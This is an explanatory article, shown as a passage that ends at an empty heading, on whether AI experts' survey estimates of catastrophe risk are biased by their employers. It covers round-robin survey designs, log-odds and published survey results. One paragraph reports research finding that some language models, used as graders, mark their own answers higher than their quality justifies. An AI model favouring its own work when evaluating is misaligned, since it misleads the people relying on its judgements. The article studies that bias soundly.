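# Self-serving optimism in expert surveys about AI catastrophe: the evidence and ways to correct it

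## What counts as self-serving optimism in a survey of AI experts

In an expert survey on AI catastrophe, people who work on artificial intelligence estimate how likely the technology is to wipe out humanity or do lasting harm on a comparable scale. Nobody can measure that probability directly, because the event has never happened and the systems most likely to cause it may not exist yet. Journalists and policymakers therefore quote the judgement of specialists, many of whom earn their living by building the technology. The concern is self-serving optimism, which means judging a risk to be lower than the evidence warrants because one's own work, employer or field is its source.

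An expert's estimate of the risk counts as self-serving optimism only if it is too low because of the expert's stake in AI. An engineer at an AI company who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may be right, or may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the job.

### The people and the questions

The most widely quoted answers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. In October 2023, Katja Grace, of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, and her team wrote to some 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Of those the invitation reached, 15% replied, 2,778 in all. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, drew on a wider pool, people who had written AI preprints, and analysed 4,260 answers from the summer of 2024. Some 77% of its respondents worked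 in universities or research organisations. Both surveys selected people because they had published research, not because they worked at one of the few companies that train the most powerful models, so the results for "AI researchers" do not measure what the staff of those companies believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants differently for a 2022 tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on settled questions) spent four months making forecasts and writing arguments meant to improve one another's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the experts came from various fields that bear on human survival, so not all of them were AI experts.

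The organisers of these projects also used different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament's organisers defined it as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes a future where people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. They randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of that question. They also asked nearly everyone about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

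| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence, once it exists, turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

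The second row has a higher median than the first, even though it describes a narrower event, since people in full control of an AI system could also use it to destroy humanity. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events.

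Outside formal surveys, people often use "p(doom)" to mean their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term has no fixed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained in September 2026 that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The same article gives estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such figures gut feeling. Any two p(doom) figures may differ partly because they refer to different outcomes. A test for self-serving optimism therefore has to put the same question to insiders and outsiders, so that the effects of wording aren't mistaken for the effects of motive.

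### Own lab, own subfield, own work

People who suspect AI experts of self-serving optimism may have any of three comparisons in mind. The first is between a person's own lab and other labs, such as whether a company's staff think its models are less likely to cause a disaster than its rivals' models. The second is between subfields, such as whether a computer vision specialist thinks vision research is less dangerous than work on autonomous agents. The third and narrowest is between a person's own work and that of colleagues, who may share both their employer and their subfield.

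A researcher may be optimistic in one of these comparisons but not in another. They might, for example, consider their employer the most reckless in the industry and their own project harmless. Loyalty and shares in the company can bias the comparison between labs, but they hardly affect the one between subfields, where unfamiliarity matters more. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that most AI researchers are experts in one branch, such as pattern recognition or knowledge representation, and not in the others or in AI safety. A vision researcher who rates vision as the safer field may be biased in its favor, or may just know it better. Evidence of bias in one comparison is therefore at best weak evidence of bias in the other two.

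Optimism about one's own share of a risk also differs from optimism about the total. Suppose two researchers at the same lab both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. One attributes one percentage point to their employer and nine to everyone else, while the other attributes five to each. The first may well be underestimating the employer's share, but both would have given the same answer on the 2023 survey. Extinction would be a single event shared by everyone, so a question about its probability measures only the total risk. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is high for the head of an AI company, but it does not show how much of the danger Amodei expects to come from Anthropic. Someone could sincerely believe that the total is high because rivals are careless, and that their own lab is the remedy.

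Questions about a shared event can still help detect optimism about the total risk. If people in the field gave lower estimates than equally informed people outside it, that would be some evidence that people in the field judge it too leniently as a whole. It would not show whether they favour their own labs over others.

To detect whether staff favour their own lab, a survey needs insiders and outsiders to rate each lab separately. The own-lab effect is the gap between how staff and outsiders rate the risk from the staff's lab, after allowing for how high each group rates risk in general. Suppose lab A's staff put the risk from A at 2% and the average risk from its rivals at 5%, while outsiders put both at 6%. The outsiders rate A's risk four percentage points higher than its staff do, but they also rate the rivals' risk one point higher. Subtracting that general difference leaves an own-lab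 effect of three points. No published survey seems to have collected such ratings from the staff of several labs, which would require a round-robin design where the staff of every lab rate every lab.

### Four reasons for a gap

Even a clean own-lab effect of three points would not show bias, because insiders can arrive at lower numbers in four quite different ways.

The innocent explanation for a gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates is that a lab's staff have true information about its risk that outsiders lack. If a company has tested an unreleased model thoroughly and found its safeguards sound, staff who have read the results should give a lower estimate than outsiders who have not. If staff know of near misses, they should give a higher one. This difference in knowledge may grow. O'Donovan and colleagues observe that companies increasingly dominate AI research and that their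 interests are likely to encourage secrecy. The remedy is disclosure. Labs can show outsiders the same test results, and researchers can then check whether the outsiders' estimates move towards the insiders'. Marking down the insiders' estimates instead would discard the best information available.

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joined them or who answered, not from how members reason. People who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to work at a company that builds it, and the remaining staff will then be more optimistic than outsiders even if the job has changed nobody's mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how strongly self-selection can move a result. Members of an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their median answer before the event was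 in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in that survey. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample, but the paper also lists changed wording, a different answer format and two years of AI progress as possible causes of the gap.

Surveys can address selection through how they recruit people and by following them over time. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views on risk, and they offered $50 for taking part. They also looked for differences between people who responded and people who didn't, and found none that would change the results much. These steps help reduce bias in who replies. To learn whether optimists are more likely to join labs or whether working at a lab makes people more optimistic, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they take the job.

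Belief distortion is bias in what a person privately thinks. Yampolskiy lists several causes of it among AI researchers: optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself less likely than others to suffer misfortune; confirmation bias; and motivated reasoning, in which people reject information that threatens their self-worth. A researcher who has spent ten years on a method, and who scrutinises arguments that it is dangerous a little harder than arguments that it is safe, will sincerely underestimate the risk. Anonymity doesn't correct this, because the researcher is already reporting what they believe. Either the survey's designers must get respondents to reason differently, or whoever combines the answers must adjust for the bias.

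In reporting distortion, a person's private belief may be sound, but they give the survey a different answer. People in AI face pressure to do this. Yampolskiy relates that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI drew concern from senior researchers about its effect on the future development and funding of the field. Their reported worry was about the consequences of publishing, not whether the paper was correct. Axios also describes commercial pressure, with shareholders and investors pushing the leading companies to build fast and stock market listings likely to add to that pressure. An employee in that position might believe 20% and write 5%. Confidentiality is the natural remedy, provided that respondents trust it, but it would not address the other three causes.

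### Conflict of interest and its rivals

The usual charge against AI insiders predates the current boom. In 2021, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that developers' success, careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI. In his view, developers find it very hard to concede that their product is unsafe because doing so would invite regulation, outside review and perhaps a moratorium. He calls the conflict of interest unquestionable and says it "would be flagged by any ethics panel". He cites as precedents tobacco companies, whose representatives assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies, which denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change.

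That argument establishes a motive but doesn't measure how much the motive changes anyone's estimate. It also mixes two of the four causes. By his own account, the oil companies knew better, which makes theirs a case of reporting distortion. But he also quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it, which describes belief distortion. If he is right, insiders should give lower estimates than outsiders, and the gap should widen with the size of the stake.

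Sociologists of technology have a different expectation. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) proposes that the people who produce technical knowledge are rather uncertain about it because they have seen where it is weak. Uncertainty falls to a trough among those one step removed, who are committed to the technology but receive its results second-hand, and rises again among outsiders and opponents. He calls it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing of it fear it. Applied to AI, his pattern suggests that the engineers who train a model should be less sure of its safety than the executives who sell it.

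Lahsen tested the certainty trough against climate modelling in a 2005 study based on interviews and participant observation, and found it too simple. Climate models are produced at many sites, so producers and users are hard to tell apart, and the modellers were sometimes less able than users to spot a model's shortcomings. AI labs present the same difficulty, because many people build a large model and few of them see all of it. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their own survey supports the certainty trough for AI, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. The support is thin, because their main comparisons are between researchers and the public and between universities and firms, and neither sorts researchers by how closely they work with the most powerful systems.

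MacKenzie's claim also concerns certainty, whereas the charge of self-serving optimism concerns the level of the estimate. Less certainty does not always mean a higher estimate. If people think a risk is small because the safeguards are good, less confidence in the safeguards means a higher estimate, so engineers should give higher estimates than executives. But for someone who starts from a high estimate, more doubt could just as easily lower it. O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions partly because a single percentage hides how unsure the respondent is.

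Self-interest could also make experts too pessimistic if their grants, posts and reputations depend on the danger being real. This would predict pessimism among AI safety researchers, who are indeed more worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found that safety researchers disagreed far more than academics or industry staff with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. But this gap is weak evidence that careers cause pessimism. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship. People also enter the field because they are already worried. And the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas, so a difference in knowledge could explain the gap at least as well as a difference in motive.

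Safety researchers at AI companies are hard to fit into all these predictions because they have built their careers on the danger of AI but are paid by companies that may cause it. Such a researcher could be pessimistic about AI in general but judge their own employer generously, and a single question about human extinction would capture only the pessimism.

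## How to separate bias from inside knowledge

A round-robin survey can pick up the leniency towards one's own employer that a question about human extinction misses.

### Every lab rates every lab

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, take part. The organisers define one incident, for example a cyberattack by a lab's own model that causes more than $1 billion in damage. They ask staff at each lab how likely each of the three labs is to have such an incident by 2030. Each figure in this made-up example is the average answer, in percent, from one lab's staff.

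| | Risk at A | Risk at B | Risk at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Staff of B | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Staff of C | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of all three groups | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Average without self-ratings | 5 | 6 | 10 |

A simple model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall level + rater group's general level + rated lab's level + own-lab effect

The overall level is the average rating across the whole table. The rater group's general level is how far that group's ratings tend to be above or below the overall level, whichever lab it is rating. The rated lab's level is how much riskier or safer than the other labs raters in general consider it. The own-lab effect applies only to the diagonal, where staff rate their own employer.

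The three self-ratings average 4 and the other six ratings average 7, so the own-lab effect is minus 3 percentage points. Because the table is complete, every group and every lab appears once among the self-ratings and twice among the others. A gloomy group or a dangerous lab therefore raises both averages by the same amount. If B's staff added four points to each of their answers, the self-ratings would average 5.3 and the others 8.3, and the effect would still be minus 3. If one lab's staff refuse to take part, differences between labs no longer cancel, and the analyst has to fit the model by regression.

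Psychologists have long used this design to study how people judge one another. Their social relations model, which Kenny (2020) describes in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, splits each judgement into a perceiver effect (how the judge sees people in general), a target effect (how people in general see the person) and a relationship effect (whatever is particular to that pair). The first two correspond to the rater group's general level and the rated lab's level. The usual model omits self-ratings, but Kwan, Diaz and colleagues (2011), in *Self as the Target and the Perceiver*, describe an extension that treats the self as one more target. The analyst subtracts the perceiver and target effects from a self-rating, and the remainder measures self-enhancement. The own-lab effect is the equivalent measure for companies.

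Kwan and colleagues use a story about four friends who audition for a university singing group to show why both corrections matter. Avani thinks she sang badly and her friends sang worse, but the judges give her 10 out of 10. Her view of herself looks inflated compared with her view of her friends, but it is far too low compared with the judges' score.

Reading a single row of the lab table can lead to the same mistake. Staff of A and staff of C both rate their own lab exactly three points lower than outsiders do, but their rows look very different. A's staff put their own lab at 2% and their rivals at 8% on average, which looks like gross favouritism. C's staff put their own lab at 7% and their rivals at 5.5%, which looks like humility only because everyone, including C's staff, thinks C is the riskiest of the three.

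Engineers already run a similar analysis on AI models that grade one another's work. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 596 prompts from nine language models, now old, and had the same models grade them. It then estimated how much each model favoured its own answers, after allowing for the model's general strictness and the quality of each answer as scored by trained human annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than the quality justified, Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Some models also favoured others from the same developer's family. People surveyed at one lab might similarly favour a rival they used to work for, so surveys should ask about past employers. But the method relies on the human scores to tell good answers from overrated ones, and nobody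 has an equivalent score for a lab's chance of causing a disaster.

### Odds instead of percentage points

Percentage points are easy to read but work badly near zero. If outsiders' estimate for a lab is 2%, subtracting three points gives a negative probability. A fall from 5% to 2% is also a much bigger change of view than a fall from 10% to 7%, although both are three points.

Log-odds avoid both problems. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A constant effect on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds by a constant factor, so the probability can never fall below zero. In the example, A's staff put the odds of an incident at their own lab at 0.39 times the outsiders' figure, B's staff at 0.48 times and C's staff at 0.68 times. The average difference in natural log-odds is −0.69, so staff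 typically put the odds at half the outsiders' figure. On this scale A's staff are the most lenient and C's the least, a difference that wasn't visible in percentage points.

The drawback is that an answer of 0% has no log-odds. The questionnaire therefore needs a lowest option, such as "less than 1 in 100,000", and the analyst has to choose a number to represent it. If many staff pick that option, the analyst's choice can change the result.

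### Why a gap is not proof of bias

Suppose the true risks are 2%, 3% and 7%. Then the nine ratings are exactly right where staff rated their own lab, and too high where they rated competitors they don't know. The own-lab effect measures only the difference between the two kinds of rating, so the ratings alone cannot show whether staff underestimate the risk from their own lab or overestimate the risk from others. Adding a panel of independent raters helps only if there is reason to think the panel is neither too harsh nor too lenient overall.

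The own-lab effect also can't measure optimism that all the labs share. If the true risks were 20%, 21% and 25%, every rating in the table would be far too low, but the own-lab effect would still be minus 3.

Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, distinguish comparative optimism, where people misjudge their risk relative to others', from absolute optimism, where they misjudge it relative to an objective figure. Someone can be optimistic in the first sense but pessimistic in the second. A woman may think she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer and still overestimate her own risk. A lab's staff could likewise think their employer is safer than its rivals and still overestimate the risk it poses.

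Another test is to look for contradictions between groups. If the staff of ten labs each rank their own lab safest, at least nine groups are wrong. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) replicated a similar, well-known finding about drivers with 1,203 participants. Most rated their own skill and safety above average, and many placed themselves far above the median, which at most half of drivers can exceed.

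A contradiction proves that someone is wrong, but not that the error is self-serving. If the true risks are 2%, 3% and 7%, B's staff are right about their own lab and overestimate the risk from A because they have never seen A's safeguards. But they know that outsiders overestimate the risk from B for lack of information, so they should suspect that they are making the same mistake about A. The organisers could show staff the whole table and ask again. If B's staff then lower their figure for A, ignorance was probably the cause. If they still believe that their own lab is the exception, favouritism becomes a better explanation, though not a certain one.

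The other test is to compare forecasts with events. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* compares people's expectations for their household finances over the coming year with what happened. This can identify which individuals were too optimistic, whereas a group average shows only that someone was. The test is nearly useless for rare disasters. If 2030 passed with no incident at any of the three labs, that outcome would be only 1.1 times as probable under the staff's figures for their own labs as under the outsiders' figures, assuming that incidents at different labs are independent.

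Smaller and more frequent events are more informative. Lab staff and outsiders could forecast whether each lab will report a security breach within a year, withdraw a model after release or miss a deadline in its own safety policy. Suppose staff give each of 50 such events a 10% chance and outsiders give each 20%. If nine happen, that result is about four times as probable under the outsiders' figure. The evidence is weaker if the events have common causes, as breaches at one company often would. The organisers also have to choose events that outsiders can verify, or a lab that hides its mishaps will make its staff look like good forecasters. People who forecast breaches well may still be poor judges of catastrophe.

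### Rare events and the appearance of optimism

Much of the psychological evidence that people think misfortune is more likely to happen to others comes from a simpler kind of question. Participants rate their risk of, for instance, a heart attack against the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks must average out to the average risk, so unbiased answers should average zero. For bad events, the average is usually below zero.

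Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that a group of people with no bias can still, on average, rate their own risk as lower than the average person's. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Suppose everyone knows their own future and compares their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3, and the other 94%, whose risk is a little below average, circle −1. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, although everyone has told the truth. For the average to be zero, those who will get the disease would have to choose a number more than fifteen times as far from zero as the rest, but the scale stops at 3.

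Sampling makes this worse. A small sample is more likely to contain too few of the unlucky minority than too many, and if it contains five future patients in a hundred instead of six, the average falls to −0.8. A survey of AI labs has the equivalent problem when labs refuse to take part. If the most dangerous lab stays out, the staff of all the others can truthfully say that they are safer than the industry average.

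Harris and Hahn's remaining artefact, base rate regression, arises because people misjudge small probabilities and have more room to err above the true figure than below it. If 6% of people will get a disease, for example, people might think the figure is 15%. Each person also has a clue, such as family history, that is bad for 80% of those who will get the disease and for 20% of those who won't. Someone who correctly combines this clue with the mistaken 15% will estimate their own risk at 41% if the clue is bad and 4% if it is good. Because the disease is rarer than people think, good clues are more common than they expect, and the average personal estimate is 13%. This is more than double the true risk but below the 15% that people assign to others, so it looks like comparative optimism.

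These artefacts depend on how rare an event is, not on how unpleasant it is, so they should also make people seem pessimistic about rare good events. Harris and colleagues tested this by asking 102 students about 40 life events. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience the bad events, but also less likely to experience the good ones, most of which the researchers had chosen to be rare. The students' estimates of how common each event was explained 58% of the variation in their answers across events, while the event's desirability explained none by itself. In four further experiments, the researchers removed the artefacts by giving participants the information they needed to estimate a single outcome. In the last two, either the participant or someone else could lose £5 depending on the red counters in a draw, and participants did not rate the loss as less likely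 when it would be their own.

The dispute is not over. Critics replied that the artefacts affect only one of several ways to measure optimism, the comparison of group averages. Harris and colleagues accept this but note that most of the research has used that method. Other researchers therefore ask people for an estimate, reveal the true base rate and ask again. Jefferson and colleagues describe experiments of this kind in which people adjusted more after good news than after bad, especially when the estimate concerned themselves. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported the same lopsided pattern for neutral events, where optimism cannot be the cause. Garrett and Sharot (2023) replied that the data did not support that conclusion, collected new data in which the pattern was absent, and listed statistical errors in the 2022 analysis. Simple replications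 of the older comparative studies don't help settle the dispute, since the artefacts would replicate too.

In surveys of AI labs, a below-zero average on a question about "the average lab" is therefore an unreliable sign of bias. A round-robin survey avoids the cramped scale by comparing insiders' and outsiders' ratings of the same lab in percent, but noise can still distort the results. Outsiders know less, so their guesses vary more, and a few very high guesses can raise their average. For example, five outsiders who answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 17% have a mean of 5% and a median of 2%. If the lab's staff all say 2%, the gap between the two groups is three percentage points using means and zero using medians.

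*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists? (2026)* addresses a similar problem in AI models that judge answers. A model that struggles with a question may prefer its own wrong answer out of confusion rather than bias. The paper's baseline is how often the judge prefers an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability. For a lab, the equivalent baseline would be the estimate of auditors who have seen the same test results as the staff but have no stake in the company.

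### Direct questions and separate ratings

A survey can ask staff directly whether their lab is safer than average, or it can ask them to rate each lab separately and leave the comparison to the analyst. A large survey of Swedish researchers used the direct form. The direct question is quick, but the results are hard to interpret. In the example, outsiders put the three labs at 5%, 6% and 10%, an average of 7%. Staff at both A and B could correctly say their lab is safer than average, because the third lab's 10% raises the mean. Asking whether a lab is in the safer half would remove that problem, but the answer still wouldn't show how much safer staff think their lab is.

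The direct form also tends to produce more apparent bias. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found that people tend to rate themselves well above their average peer (a standardised difference of 0.78). The effect was larger in studies that asked for a direct comparison than in those that asked for separate ratings. These were ratings of abilities and character, not of risk, but research by the psychologist Justin Kruger suggests a reason that would apply to both. When people compare themselves with the average person, they think about themselves and give too little thought to the other person. An engineer who considers a disaster at their own lab very unlikely may then answer "less likely than average" without having considered the other labs, which separate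 questions would require them to do.

Staff who rate both their own lab and its rivals can see what the survey is measuring, and may even out their answers to look fair. The organisers can avoid this by randomly assigning some staff to rate only their own lab and others to rate only its rivals. The group averages still fill the table, but the analyst can no longer check whether individuals who favour their own lab are also lenient towards the others.

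Respondents may also be more optimistic about risks they feel they can control. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a study of more than 8,600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, found much stronger comparative optimism about catching the virus than about falling severely ill from it. Participants also thought infection was more controllable. Lab staff may likewise be more optimistic about accidents they feel they can prevent than about a foreign state stealing a model. Their control over accidents may be real, so greater optimism about them would not by itself show an illusion.

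### Whether to leave out self-ratings

The simplest protection against favouritism is to average only the outsiders' ratings. In the example, this raises the three labs' averages from 4%, 5% and 9% to 5%, 6% and 10%. But it also discards the answers of the people who know each lab best.

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied the committees of scientists who judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Using almost 100,000 applications, Li separated bias from expertise by testing whether reviewers favoured applications from their own area whatever their quality, and whether they were better at telling the good ones from the bad. Li found both. Each additional permanent committee member who worked in an applicant's area raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But the link between an application's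 quality and its success was also more than 50% stronger when such a member was present. Treating those applicants as if they had no connection to the committee would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%, as measured by later publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

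The reviewers were judging other people's work in their own field, which is more like a researcher rating a subfield than an employee rating an employer. An employee has more at stake and may be more biased. But biased ratings can still be informative. Zell and colleagues point out that a consistent bias can accompany a nearly perfect ranking, and in the example the three self-ratings put the labs in the same order as the outsiders do.

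A compromise is to count self-ratings but give them less weight. If outsiders are right on average and the two groups' errors are independent, the expected squared error is smallest when the self-rating gets a weight of V / (V + v + b²), where V is the variance of the outsiders' errors, v is the variance of the staff's errors apart from their bias, and b is the size of the bias. Suppose staff are biased by three points and otherwise miss by about one. If outsiders typically miss by four points, the self-rating should get a weight of 16/26, or 62%, despite the bias. If outsiders typically miss by only one point, the weight falls to 1/11, or 9%. For lab A, the combined estimate would be 3.2% in the first case and 4.7% in the second.

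Nobody knows these quantities for catastrophic risk. Scored forecasts of smaller incidents could give a rough idea of them, as they do in performance weighting, where experts with better records count for more. Giving self-ratings less weight makes most sense when labs keep their test results secret and outsiders are mostly guessing. Leaving self-ratings out is safer when auditors have seen the same evidence as the staff, or when regulators will act on the results, which gives staff a reason to understate the risk. Leaving them out would not stop staff from overstating the risk at rival labs, since those ratings would still count.

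## Surveys that compare experts by employer

No existing survey can measure an own-lab effect, but several record where respondents work, which allows a cruder comparison between company and university researchers. In the two largest of these surveys, the two groups seemed about equally worried about catastrophe. This is some evidence against a strong industry-wide bias, but very little evidence about bias at the labs that build the most powerful models.

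### Firms and universities

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% among both industry and academic respondents. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity.

| Long-run effect | Industry (median) | Academia (median) |
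|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Industry researchers gave slightly higher chances to the good outcomes and the same chances to the bad ones. They may be overrating the benefits of what their employers sell, but the bottom two rows give no evidence that they underrate the risk.

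Estimates differed less by employer than by where respondents had studied. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. The comparison by employer does not adjust for this difference. If the companies in the sample employ relatively many people who studied in Asia, those employees' higher estimates could hide lower ones among their colleagues.

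In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 authors, picked at random from a list of about 165,000, and offered no payment. They didn't ask for probabilities. Their main question on risk was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and they sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. About 3% of respondents named existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was much the same in industry and academia.

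The similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 23% of the sample worked outside universities and research organisations, and some of those worked for governments, so firm staff wrote at most about 850 of the answers. With so few, a difference of up to about 1.4 percentage points could be due to chance. If firm staff were a third less likely than academics to name existential risk (say, 2.5% against 3.7%), the survey could easily fail to detect it. The existential risk category is also narrow, because the UCL team counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and about disempowerment (1%) separately, although someone with any of these worries might have the AI Impacts outcome in mind.

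The sectors did differ on other questions. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is the clearest sign of greater optimism in firms, and it is what we would expect if that optimism were self-serving. But researchers can think the public worries too much and still be worried themselves, or they may think the public worries about the wrong things. Researchers in both sectors were about equally likely to say that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

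The written answers don't fit a simple commercial motive either. Company staff were more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), even though hype helps sell their employers' products. They were also slightly more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named environmental harm, compared with 2% of university researchers. This gap does look self-serving, since companies' computing causes some of that harm, but only about 50 people in the whole survey named the environment.

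A question about training data comes closer to testing self-interest, because companies that train models save money if they can use any public text or image for free. About 43% of industry researchers said that companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics, a difference that was not statistically significant. If working for a company strongly influenced answers, the effect should have appeared here. However, many of these respondents may work for companies that don't train large models and so would gain nothing from looser rules.

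O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the American public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. This fits poorly with Yampolskiy's argument that developers play down danger to avoid outside control, although the result for all experts may not hold for those who work at companies.

### OpenAI and MIRI in 2021

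An older and much smaller survey did report results for a named leading lab. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several academic institutes, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The average answer was about 21% among respondents from OpenAI and 80% among those from MIRI.

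This is the largest gap between employers in any survey discussed here, but it rests on a handful of people. Only 27 respondents named an employer, of whom five named MIRI and none named DeepMind. Those who named no employer averaged 45%, more than twice the OpenAI figure of 21%. If the most worried OpenAI staff were also the most likely not to name their employer, 21% is too low. Bensinger, who ran the survey, removed respondents' names before publishing the answers but could see them himself, and his employer was known for its pessimism. Reporting distortion could therefore have pushed answers in either direction.

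Most of the gap is probably a selection effect, since people who think catastrophe is likely have good reason to join MIRI. The OpenAI respondents were also an unusual group, because Bensinger wanted answers only from people who researched long-term AI topics. We don't know what the rest of OpenAI's staff believed in 2021. The respondents' 21% doesn't suggest complacency, since it is higher than the 16% that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave on average for extinction or disempowerment, though the questions differ.

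A second survey of the same community that year shows how much the results depend on which organisations are surveyed. Of its 75 respondents, 43 named an employer, and only one of those worked at MIRI. The average estimate of existential catastrophe from AI was 23%, compared with 40% on Bensinger's question, even though the second survey also counted deliberate misuse. The wording and answer format also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the mix of employers.

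### Do probability questions steer people?

The question behind the AI Impacts result has drawn objections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the organisers framed it. The article also reported critics' complaint that effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity, focuses on speculative scenarios and so distracts from present harms such as discrimination. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to describe the danger in their own terms. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

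Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. The survey's four differently worded questions about extinction-like outcomes gave similar medians. Some critics suspect that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller, because they aren't used to thinking in probabilities. Grace replies that somebody who believed 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny numbers too.

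The point about rounding is a good answer to the idea that respondents were simply confused. The agreement between the four questions is less reassuring, because all four ask for a percentage and mention extinction, so they could share the same bias. In the experiment that produced far lower estimates among college graduates, participants first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" rather than as a percentage. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are better. Both points are fair, but they leave the true level of concern uncertain.

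The UCL question also influences the answers, because it asks for a single worry. Respondents can name a harm that is already happening instead of a disaster they think unlikely but enormous. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still write "misinformation". The two surveys agree more than their publicity suggests. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven possible problems, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

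A comparison between employers depends less on how high the estimates are than on how much the two groups differ. If the percentage format triples everybody's odds, the ratio between the two groups' odds stays the same. The format could still hide a difference by drawing both groups towards the same familiar number, such as 5%. A future survey could check this by giving a random half of each group the "1 in X" format. If the medians of firm and university researchers differed in that format, that would suggest the percentage format produced the equal medians of 2023.

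### Who did not reply

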